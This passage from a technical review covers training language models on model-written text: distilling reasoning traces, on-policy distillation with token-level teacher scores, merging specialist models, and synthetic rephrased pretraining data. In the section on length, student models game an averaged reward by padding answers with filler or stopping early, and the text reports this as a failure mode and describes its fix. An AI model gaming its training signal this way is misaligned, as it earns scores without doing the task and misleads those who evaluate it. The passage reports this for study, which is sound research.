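Newer teachers have since produced much more such text. *SoFT* (2026) cites public collections of a million traces each from GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.5, two Chinese models. The strongest published recipe from 2026 is for training agents, which carry out computer tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 records of a teacher working through such tasks. The model's average over seven agent benchmarks rose from 22.8 to 44.8 per cent, and its score on SWE-Bench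 Verified, which tests models on fixing real software, rose from 29.1 to 54.0 per cent. The best earlier model built on open data, fine-tuned from the same Qwen model on 264,000 examples, averaged 40.9 per cent across the seven benchmarks.

Several of the earlier lessons held for agents. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks and found that the choice of source again mattered most. The highest-scoring model was again not necessarily the best teacher. Having a model rewrite the tasks to make them harder or clearer gave no reliable benefit. Unlike in the earlier results, drawing repeatedly on a few top sources brought diminishing returns in the largest training runs, so Raoof and colleagues added more sources for variety.

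### Small students and long reasoning

The capacity gap also appears when the student trains on text. Li and colleagues had one model write long chains of thought for 7,500 mathematics problems and another of similar size write short ones, then trained ten students on each set. The table shows the average score on five mathematics benchmarks for the students from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Student's parameters | Long reasoning | Short reasoning |
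|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short reasoning, and larger ones learned more from long reasoning. The four Llama students followed the same pattern. Teacher size had a similar effect. The smallest student scored 20.4 with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 16.9 with a 72-billion-parameter one, while the 7-billion-parameter student gained 6.6 points from the larger teacher.

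A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap, so size may not be the real cause. Li and colleagues suspect that small models know too little of the subject to follow the reasoning. DeepSeek's smallest student, which did well on AIME, started from a specialised model of this kind and trained on about 80 times as many reasoning traces. The test may also have exaggerated the gap, because Li and colleagues had the students always choose the most probable next token, and DeepSeek found that this makes models with long reasoning repeat themselves more.

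Mixing long and short traces largely solves the problem. With one long trace for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) extends this idea by using a formula to estimate how well a set of examples suits a particular student, and selects new examples as the student improves.

### Errors that compound

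Another problem, which affects students of any size, is that the student continues the teacher's text during training but its own text in use. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has to continue from a situation its training never covered, where another mistake is more likely. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice ends up in.

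The longer an answer is, the more likely the student is to go off course while writing it. Suppose the student has a fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of going off course at each token and never recovers. The probability that it is still on course after $T$ tokens is $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. The mathematics examples in DeepSeek's dataset average about 6,100 tokens. If the chance is one in 10,000 per token, the student would finish an answer of that length on course 54 per cent of the time. If it is one in 1,000, the figure falls to 0.2 per cent. As long as this rarely happens, the amount of text written off course grows with the square of the length, because an answer twice as long has twice as many chances to go off course and, on average, twice as much text after the point where it does.

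Real students do better than this because long traces contain corrections, which students learn to make. Raoof and colleagues found that agents learned more from records with more turns, possibly because these show the teacher recovering from more failed commands. But those are the teacher's own mistakes, which may differ from the student's. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports leading results for a 4-billion-parameter student trained on 448,000 examples, but still names this mismatch as a key limitation of fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. More text from the teacher does not remove this mismatch, which is the main argument for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher scores the text.

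## Grading the student's own attempts token by token

On-policy distillation removes this mismatch because the teacher also scores what the student writes after a mistake. The student learns what the teacher would do in the situations the student reaches.

### How the scoring works

Thinking Machines describes a simple version with four steps:

1. The student writes an attempt at a prompt, and the program records the probability that the student gave each token.
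2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes the probability that it would have given each of those tokens in the same place.
3. For each token, the program subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's. The difference is the token's advantage.
4. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The updated student then writes the next attempts.

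For token $y_t$, which follows the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, the advantage is

$$A_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a student is working out 5 + 2 × 3 and has written "First, we". The table gives invented probabilities for three possible next tokens.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
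| "add" | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.3 |
| "multiply" | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.69 |
| "compute" | 0.10 | 0.34 | +1.2 |

If the student writes "add", which leads to the wrong answer 21, the advantage is ln(0.06/0.6), or −2.3, and the update makes "add" less likely. If it writes "multiply", the advantage is ln(0.6/0.3), or +0.69, and "multiply" becomes more likely. Weighted by the student's probabilities, the three advantages average −1.05, which is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. Each token's advantage, with its sign flipped, is therefore a noisy estimate of that divergence, and training on many tokens reduces it. When the two models assign the same probabilities, every advantage is zero.

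The lowest scores tend to fall where an attempt goes wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, ignoring that the ice would melt. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it.

The method needs little new software. In an RLHF program, a developer can replace the earlier copy of the student used for the KL penalty with the teacher and remove the other reward. Scoring an attempt also takes less compute than writing one, because the teacher reads the whole attempt in one pass, whereas writing takes one pass per token. But the developer needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens, so the method doesn't work with a teacher that returns only text.

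The idea comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns by copying an expert. Song and Zheng trace it to DAgger, a 2011 algorithm in which the learner acts and the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reaches. This makes the total error grow at most in proportion to the length of the task, rather than its square. Generalized Knowledge Distillation applied the approach to large language models, with an adjustable mixture of student and teacher text, and MiniLLM combined it with the reverse KL. Song and Zheng caution that DAgger assumes an expert who knows the right action everywhere. A teacher model's predictions can become unreliable when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would write.

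### Thousands of scores instead of one reward

On-policy distillation scores each token of the student's attempt, so an attempt of 6,000 tokens gets 6,000 scores rather than the single reward a verifier would give. It also provides a training signal when every attempt at a problem fails.

To measure the difference, Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, then used the result to teach the original base model. Distillation reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Distillation also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches, so the company estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation. In another test, training on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem brought the student roughly to its teacher's level on AIME, so the student must have been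 learning how to reason rather than memorizing answers.

The saving applies only once the teacher exists. Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, and that distillation then copies the strategy without repeating the search. The scores measure agreement with the teacher rather than correctness, so a sound step that the teacher would rarely take gets a negative advantage.

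Frequent feedback does not necessarily add new abilities, because tokens that the student never writes are never scored. Thinking Machines therefore first fine-tunes the student on the teacher's text, which can make unfamiliar tokens likely, and then trains it on its own attempts. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the original and distilled versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The distilled versions did clearly better with up to 64 attempts, but the original largely caught up with more. This suggests that distillation mostly made existing solutions easier to find.

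### Qwen3 and the cost of ten more points

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. The Qwen team first fine-tuned its smaller models on text from larger ones, then trained them on their own attempts, with a teacher of 32 or 235 billion parameters.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
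| Fine-tuning on teacher text | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better scores with a tenth of the GPU hours, but the gain in quality was much smaller than the saving in compute. Its lead on AIME 2024 was 6.8 points, or about two of the test's 30 problems, and its lead on GPQA Diamond was two points.

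The 1,800 hours don't include the fine-tuning that both routes started from. They also don't include the time spent training the teachers, the largest Qwen3 models, which had already gone through four stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning.

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter student that it had fine-tuned on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 60 to 70 per cent. The company estimates that fine-tuning alone would need a total of 2 million prompts to reach the same score. The table gives the computation for each method, in units of 10²⁰ operations.

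| Costs counted | More teacher text | On-policy distillation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 15 | 0.8 | 18 |
| Plus the teacher's scoring | 15 | 1.7 | 9 |
| Plus the teacher's writing | 49 | 1.7 | 30 |

The saving is ninefold if someone has already published the teacher's text, as with OpenThoughts3, and thirtyfold for a new task where the teacher would have to write everything. Thinking Machines estimates that the saving in GPU hours is eighteenfold, because many chips can share the scoring efficiently.

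All three ratios depend on the extrapolated 2 million prompts, and none counts the teacher's training. They also leave out the first 400,000 prompts, which both routes need. Including those on both sides would reduce the advantage to roughly three- or fourfold. However, Thinking Machines counted the scoring as if a 32-billion-parameter model had done it. The actual teacher was Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the student's own base model, which gave slightly better results than the larger model.

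### Merging specialist models

Large laboratories also use on-policy distillation to combine several models into one. Mathematics, programming and instruction following require different kinds of reinforcement learning. If a developer trains one model on all three at once, the training signals can interfere with each other, and if it trains the model on them in sequence, later stages can erode earlier skills.

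*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution that the Chinese company Xiaomi uses. The developer fine-tunes a base model on a broad mixture of tasks, then makes several copies and trains each by reinforcement learning in one domain. These specialists become the teachers. The student starts from the same fine-tuned model and attempts prompts from every domain. A program sends each attempt to the specialist in that domain, which scores it.

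They compared this method with the alternatives on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement each combined model kept, averaged over the three domains.

| Method | Improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning, one domain after another | 78% |
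| Fine-tuning on the specialists' text | 82% |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 86% |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 88% |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 94% |

The lead over joint reinforcement learning is modest, and on AIME 2025 the jointly trained model did slightly better. The student needed about 25,000 to 30,000 attempts to approach its teachers in instruction following and software engineering, compared with 150,000 to 180,000 for joint training. But each specialist had already used about as many attempts as joint training, so the whole procedure does not save any. A clearer advantage is that teams can develop their specialists in parallel, and a failed run in one domain does not force the others to restart. Ma and colleagues also repeated the procedure, training new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the merged model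 and distilling again, which raised the score from 94 to 99 per cent of the original specialists' improvement.

Xiaomi used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. The model matched or beat the relevant specialist on five of seven benchmarks and trailed by 0.8 and 2.2 points on the other two.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same approach on a larger scale. DeepSeek replaced the stage in which it had trained its previous model by reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. More than ten specialists now teach a single student, and training minimises a weighted sum of their reverse KL divergences:

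$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist. DeepSeek computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary at every position, because it found that single-token estimates were noisy and often made training unstable. In the arithmetic example, a single token gives an advantage from −2.3 to +1.2, while the full calculation gives the average of −1.05 every time.

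The full calculation takes some engineering because the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and teachers can have more than a trillion parameters. DeepSeek stores each teacher's last internal state instead of its logits and reconstructs the logits when needed. It also sorts the training examples by teacher, so that each chip holds only one teacher's output layer in memory at a time. Smaller experiments suggest that the full calculation is not always necessary. Ma and colleagues got slightly better results from single tokens than from each teacher's 64 most probable tokens, although they used only three closely related teachers.

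Some developers use an earlier version of the same model as the teacher. According to *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another large Chinese model, successive stages of reinforcement learning eroded skills the model had learned earlier. Its developers therefore finished training with on-policy distillation, using checkpoints saved at the end of those stages as teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as a memory of an earlier training stage.

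Thinking Machines reports a small experiment of this kind in which it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and ordinary chat. Accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 18 to 36 per cent, but the instruction-following score fell from 85 to 79. The company then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the fine-tuned model using unrelated chat prompts, which brought the instruction-following score back up to 83 and raised accuracy on the documents to 41 per cent.

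### Strong teachers that do not help

Many combinations of teacher and student work poorly, even when the teacher is much better at the task. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, attribute this partly to incompatible ways of reasoning. They measured how much the teacher's most likely tokens at each position overlapped with the student's. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers of similar ability. One teacher was a base model trained directly with reinforcement learning, and the other was the standard post-trained Qwen3-4B. The first overlapped more with the student from the start and produced better results, which stayed better even after the overlap had evened out.

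A compatible teacher must also have learned something the student has not. Li, Zuo and colleagues took the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as their student and tried two teachers with similar scores in mathematics. One was JustRL-1.5B, which other researchers had made from the same model by further reinforcement learning, and the other was the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which scored slightly higher. Distillation from JustRL closed more than 80 per cent of the gap between student and teacher, and the overlap rose from 72 to 91 per cent. Distillation from the 7-billion-parameter model brought no improvement. That model had been trained on the same R1 traces as the student, so its higher score apparently reflected a closer fit to material the student had already seen.

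They then reversed the roles and made JustRL the student. It lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning when its own earlier version was the teacher. It fell to about the same level when the 7-billion-parameter model was the teacher, even though that model scores slightly higher than JustRL. The training had moved the student towards the teacher's way of reasoning without passing on the teacher's success.

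In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) saw learning stall before the student matched its teacher. The table shows their seven main runs, each with 200 updates. In the first run, the task is programming and the teacher was made by training the student further. The other runs vary the task and the teacher.

| Student | Teacher | Largest fall in loss | Accuracy gain (points) | Gap closed |
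|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, programming | Same model after more RL | 99.5% | 7.7 | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | Qwen3-14B | 40.5% | 0.8 | 13% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B after more RL | 65.1% | 22.8 | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 2.1 | 14% |
| R1's 1.5B student, mathematics | JustRL-1.5B | 96.3% | 12.0 | 71% |
| R1's 1.5B student, mathematics | Skywork-7B | 37.7% | 6.3 | 20% |
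| R1's 1.5B student, mathematics | R1's 7B student | 34.3% | 2.8 | 16% |

During training, the loss fell by an average of 96.2 per cent with teachers made from the student by reinforcement learning, and by 25.1 per cent with larger teachers. In the runs that Zhao, Zhao and colleagues examined more closely, a measure of the learning signal dropped about tenfold with larger teachers while more than 60 per cent of the loss remained. They proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, training can approach a teacher whose weights are close enough to the student's, but they have not established why the signal fades with other teachers. A run that stalls can still improve the student's accuracy. The largest gain, 22.8 points, came from a larger teacher that had undergone extra reinforcement learning, even though less than half of the gap closed.

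Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text first considerably improved the results for Li, Zuo and colleagues, whose student was a base model. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues found no benefit with students that had already had post-training. In one of their tests, the student scored 40.2 per cent with this preparation and 42.7 per cent without it. A base model probably has more to gain from learning how the teacher answers.

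### Length and unfamiliar text

Students can also improve their scores by changing the length of their answers. Wang and colleagues trace this to averaging advantages over an attempt. Suppose 1,000 tokens of bad reasoning have a total advantage of −500, or −0.5 per token. Adding 9,000 filler tokens with an advantage of zero raises the average to −0.05. In some runs, answers grew until they hit the length limit, and accuracy collapsed. In others, the student wrote a standard opening to which the teacher assigned high probability and stopped before the difficult part.

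Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL "unhackable", because a low value always means that the teacher assigns a high probability to the student's behaviour. The runs by Wang and colleagues show that this protection can fail when training averages over tokens. Capping extreme advantages or compressing them logarithmically stopped both problems and gave better results than ordinary on-policy distillation across seven benchmarks.

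Even without such shortcuts, the teacher's scores become less useful later in a long attempt. Li, Zuo and colleagues cut off student attempts at different points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of student text, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Training worked best when attempts were limited to between 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, it became unstable late in the run, and in the longest setting the instability began at the end of the answers and spread towards the beginning. Song and Zheng warned about this problem, which could be serious for agents because their tasks involve very long records.

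The worst failure came when Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much stronger model not made from the student. The initial divergence between teacher and student was about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the specialist. When training used scores for single tokens, the student ended at 45.6 per cent on AIME 2025, about where it had started, whereas the specialist had brought it to 51.5 per cent. When training used the teacher's 64 most probable tokens, it broke down after about 18 steps, and the student finished below 1 per cent.

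The Qwen team successfully used the same 235-billion-parameter model as one of its two teachers. But the team had first fine-tuned its students on text from its own larger models, whereas Ma and colleagues' student had learned mathematics mainly from a different public collection. That difference may explain the opposite results, although no experiment has isolated its effect.

### Fresh attempts or stored ones

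*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the student has to keep writing new attempts as it learns. In the paper's alternative, Semi-OPD, the student writes one attempt per prompt before training, the teacher scores each attempt once, and training uses this fixed set. The advantages still change, because the program recomputes the student's probabilities at each step.

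The stored attempts gave better final results than fresh ones in 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs, and were behind by at most 2.6 points in the other three. They also made training up to 11.4 times faster. In one comparison, a 1.7-billion-parameter student started at an average of 9.0 per cent on four mathematics tests and reached 26.2 with fresh attempts and 39.8 with stored ones. Part of that difference comes from a longer limit on the fresh attempts. With the same limit for both, stored attempts were ahead by 9.5 points.

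Stored attempts helped most when the two models' most likely tokens initially overlapped little. Across the 17 pairs, the correlation between initial overlap and the advantage of stored attempts was −0.73. Zhao, Fu and colleagues suggest that, with a poorly matched teacher, a student that keeps writing new attempts drifts into longer text, on which the teacher's scores are less reliable. The original attempts are usually shorter and contain more tokens the teacher rates as likely. A fixed collection of the teacher's answers gave worse results, so the stored attempts still have to come from the student. With an overlap of 89 per cent, training on stored attempts and training on new ones both reached 74.1 per cent, but using stored attempts took less than a quarter of the time.

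The method depends on a student that can already write reasonable answers. When the student was a base model, its initial attempts were too poor to learn from, and fresh attempts worked better.

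## Rewriting and inventing text for pre-training

Models can also write the text that other models are pre-trained on. Developers started doing this because pre-training takes trillions of tokens and good human writing is limited. The developers of Beam, a model from November 2026, collected 13.7 trillion distinct tokens and repeated data to reach 23.8 trillion, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). On average, each text appeared in training 1.7 times and each piece of code 2.3 times.

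Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, cite a 2023 finding that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, but that returns fall rapidly after about 40 passes. In their test, a 3-billion-parameter model trained 20 times on the same 10 billion tokens averaged 47.7 per cent on six question-answering benchmarks. The same model averaged 53.2 per cent when trained on 200 billion tokens without repetition.

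Web text also differs from what people want a model to write. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only about 3 per cent of web text is conversational, although chat is a main use of language models.

### Two ways to make new text

A developer can give a model a topic and ask for a textbook chapter, a story or an exercise, in which case the facts come from the model's weights. The developer can also give it a web page to rewrite, and then most of the facts come from the page.

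Invented text came first. In 2023, the TinyStories project trained very small models on simple stories written by GPT-4. Microsoft's phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, learned mainly from synthetic textbooks and matched the benchmark scores of much larger models. Cosmopedia followed in 2024. It is an open collection of 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by Mixtral 8x7B, a model anyone could download. Later phi models again included selected web text.

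WRAP, a 2024 method, made rephrasing popular. It uses a fairly small model to rewrite web pages in other styles, such as questions and answers, and it made pre-training more than three times faster. NVIDIA then used several rewriting prompts to produce a much larger collection, Nemotron-CC. Another project, REWIRE, rewrites pages that quality filters would otherwise discard.

### From a web page to questions and answers

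Here is an invented gardening post: "Tomatoes are FINALLY in!! My neighbour swears you should wait until the nights stay above 10 degrees. Last year I planted on 2 May, we got a frost on the 9th and I lost all twelve. Never again lol. Share | Print | 14 comments".

One of the Nemotron-CC prompts is an instruction to write up to eight questions of different kinds about the facts in a text, with an answer to each. For this post, a model might write the following.

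| Question | Answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| When is it safe to plant tomatoes outdoors? | When nights stay above 10 °C | The post, where it is a neighbour's opinion |
| How long after planting did the frost come? | Seven days | Subtracting two dates in the post |
| Why does frost kill tomato plants? | Ice crystals damage their cells | The rewriting model's own knowledge |

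The rewrite keeps the temperature and spells out a calculation that the post left to the reader. The third answer adds a fact that was not in the post. The rewrite leaves out the neighbour, so an opinion now reads as established fact, and it assumes that "degrees" means Celsius. It also removes the website's buttons, which is an improvement, and the slang. A student model trained only on such pages would learn little about how people actually write.

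Real rewrites can omit facts, garble them or fail to follow the prompt. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) print several versions of a web page about the architect Paul Revere Williams. One says that he designed more than 2,500 buildings, about 2,000 of them in Los Angeles. The FAQ version keeps the total but drops the Los Angeles figure, and it garbles the account of his election as the first black fellow of the American Institute of Architects. A prompt asking for a mathematical word problem produced a biographical question with no mathematics in it.

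Rewriting usually shortens a text. In *From Data to Device* (2026), Qwen3-8B rewrote 84 billion tokens of lower-quality German web text into 73 billion, probably by leaving out repetitive and colloquial passages. A model trained only on the rewrites did about as well as models trained on web text that was better to begin with. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains the rewriting model with rewards that include faithfulness to the source, to limit how much it makes up.

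### How much faster a model learns

Maini, Dorna and colleagues at DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, compared their own rephrasing method, BeyondWeb, with earlier ones by training models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The training mixtures combined 60 per cent web text from RedPajama, a lightly filtered public collection, with 40 per cent synthetic text. The table shows each 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on 14 benchmarks after training on 180 billion tokens.

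| Synthetic part of the mixture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (RedPajama only) | 56.6% |
| Questions and answers (WRAP) | 58.4% |
| Cosmopedia | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-Synth, the best part of Nemotron-CC's synthetic text | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb | 63.7% |

A model trained on BeyondWeb matched the final accuracy of one trained on RedPajama after 23.2 billion tokens, 7.7 times faster, and that of one trained on Nemotron-Synth after 66.2 billion tokens, 2.7 times faster.

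These figures leave out the compute used to write the text. Part of the gain over RedPajama also comes from selection, because BeyondWeb rewrites pages already chosen for quality. Nemotron-Synth also starts from selected pages, so 2.7 is the more informative figure. DatologyAI, which sells this kind of service, has not released the dataset, so others cannot easily check either figure.

A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of rewriting. Maini, Dorna and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, with most of the mixtures drawing on only 10 billion tokens of original web text. Repeating that text gave a score of 45.5 per cent, and using 20 billion tokens of unrepeated web text gave 46.2. Adding a model's continuations of the original text also gave 46.2, adding summaries gave 46.7, and adding BeyondWeb's rewrites gave 50.4. Cosmopedia's textbooks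 scored 47.1, only slightly higher than the summaries, which suggests that much of the textbooks' benefit comes from packing information into fewer words.

Maini, Dorna and colleagues conclude that well-designed synthetic text can overcome a shortage of data, but they acknowledge that the model writing the continuations had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added its own knowledge. The rewrites could also contain added knowledge, so the experiment does not show how much a developer could gain if the original 10 billion tokens were all the text in existence.

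### How much synthetic text to mix in

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrote unfiltered web pages, either in clear encyclopaedic English or as questions and answers, and also wrote textbook chapters from keywords. For each mixture, they fitted the student's loss on held-out human text to

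$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, $B$ and $\beta$ describe how quickly the loss falls with more text, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited text.

With large amounts of training text, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text on its own was no faster. Model-written textbooks on their own were clearly worse than web text, and a mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text only after about 20 billion tokens. In a finer search, the best share of encyclopaedic rewrites was always about 30 per cent. The best share of question-and-answer rewrites fell from about 50 towards 30 per cent as models and datasets grew, and the best share of textbooks was often below 5 per cent in the smaller runs. Kang and colleagues see signs of model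 collapse with the textbooks but not with the rewrites. Model collapse is a loss of variety and accuracy from training on model output.

Niklaus and colleagues found that a much higher share of synthetic text worked best. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens and averaged the results of 12 benchmarks. Models trained on filtered web text from a collection called DCLM scored 13.8. Models trained on mixtures of selected web text and rewrites scored 15.1 with 10 per cent synthetic text and 16.8 with 60 per cent, and scores stayed about level up to 90 per cent.

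One study measured loss on varied human text, which is higher when a student has rarely seen some of the styles. The other used benchmarks, many of which consist of questions and answers, much like the rewrites. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training text with text that resembles the test. Their students gained most in reading comprehension and factual knowledge but did worse than the DCLM model on two tests of common sense. Leaving out web text lowered the score for all four of their formats, in the worst case from 14.3 to 12.3. Both studies support mixing rewrites with web text, but neither gives a ratio that suits every purpose.

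*It's All Training* (2026) argues for training without web text. Its dataset, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning, answers and other exercises, based mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on it scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than identical models trained on Wikipedia itself or on educational PDFs, even after those models received extra training in answering questions. It came within 5 points of Qwen3-0.6B, which had trained on many times more text, but lagged on tests of broad web knowledge. On the benchmarks that Niklaus and colleagues used, a model trained on SYNTH alone scored 10.0, compared with 13.8 for one trained on DCLM. SYNTH may be a good way to teach a small model a chosen body of knowledge, but it has not yet replaced web text for general training.

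### Does a bigger generator write better text?

Using a bigger model to rephrase pages helps only up to a modest size. Three studies varied the size of this model while keeping its family and prompts the same.

| Study | Generators | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Maini, Dorna and colleagues | Llama 1B, 3B, 8B | 47.3%, 48.8%, 49.2% |
| Kang and colleagues | Llama 3B, 8B, 70B | 8B better than 3B; 70B no better than 8B, and worse for encyclopaedic rewrites |
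| Niklaus and colleagues | Gemma 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Scores of 13.8, 15.3, 15.1, 14.7, 14.8 |

The threshold varies between studies, from about 1 to 8 billion parameters, possibly because their prompts differ. Harder instructions raise the threshold. Using REWIRE's prompt, in which the model has to plan like an expert before rewriting, Niklaus and colleagues got better results with a 4-billion-parameter generator than with a 1-billion one, but no further gain with 12 or 27 billion.

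The prompt mattered more than the generator's size. The next table compares results from different prompts, using the same 1-billion-parameter Gemma model and source pages. Half of each mixture was the original web text, which scored 11.8 when used alone.

| Rewritten as | Student's score |
|---|---|
| Mathematical problem with a solution | 15.3 |
| Table with a question | 14.8 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
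| Frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Encyclopaedic paraphrase | 13.1 |
| Summary | 13.0 |
| Textbook-style passage of facts | 11.8 |

The best and worst prompts differed by 3.5 points, while increasing the rewriting model from 1 to 27 billion parameters lowered the score by half a point. The source text also matters, but less when the rest of the mixture is good. When Niklaus and colleagues mixed selected web text with rewrites of poor pages, the student scored 13.0, compared with 14.3 for rewrites of good pages. Both mixtures beat the selected web text alone. The score was only 9.6 when poor pages supplied both the rewrites and the rest of the mixture. Maini, Dorna and colleagues also found a small advantage for good source pages, of 0.6 percentage points.

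A generator's general ability is a poor guide to its usefulness. Maini, Dorna and colleagues compared four rephrasers, and the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training text. Niklaus and colleagues compared six generators with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the best was SmolLM2, which had been trained on rewriting tasks. Its mathematics was poor, and 23 per cent of a sample of 10,000 outputs contained no digits. Only 57 per cent of its equations were correct, compared with 79 per cent for Qwen 3. But Qwen 3 was far more repetitive. More than three quarters of its outputs began with the word "Problem", and it used only 40 different openings, compared with 1,897 for SmolLM2. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than following the format exactly.

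A generator can even be smaller than its student. When half of the training text was tables written by the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, a 6.2-billion-parameter student's score rose from 13.4 to 18.6. These students trained on only 21 billion tokens, so they may not have been more capable than the generator. Still, rephrasing relies much less on a strong teacher than distillation does, because most of the knowledge comes from the page. None of these experiments tested the effect of generator size on invented text, where the generator's knowledge should matter more because it has to supply the facts itself.

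Rephrasing also takes much less compute with a small generator. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 and their four best formats to write FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 GPU hours. They estimate that REWIRE took about 352,000 GPU hours to produce 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Scaling up synthetic problems

Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, examined how far such gains continue. Their system, SynthLLM, selects mathematical web pages, extracts concepts from them and combines concepts from different pages into new questions, which another model answers. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on up to 4.5 billion tokens of this material and fitted the error rate on a mathematics benchmark to

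$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

The added term $D_l$ represents what the model had already learned about the subject during pre-training. Because the experiment started with pre-trained models, it is closer to post-training than to pre-training from scratch.

Curves fitted to smaller amounts of data correctly predicted the results at 4.5 billion tokens, where the 3-billion-parameter model reached 60.0 per cent accuracy and the 8-billion one 71.3. Qin and colleagues extended the curves and estimated that gains would start to level off at about 300 billion tokens, with the larger model near its best at 1 trillion and the smaller at 4 trillion. These estimates reach up to 900 times beyond the measured data. They also put the 3-billion-parameter model ahead of the 8-billion one at 1 trillion tokens, by 83.1 to 82.6 per cent, which is hard to believe of two models from the same family.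 The experiment shows that a few billion tokens of synthetic mathematics bring steady, predictable gains, but it is weak evidence about the effect of trillions.

### How much synthetic text recent models use

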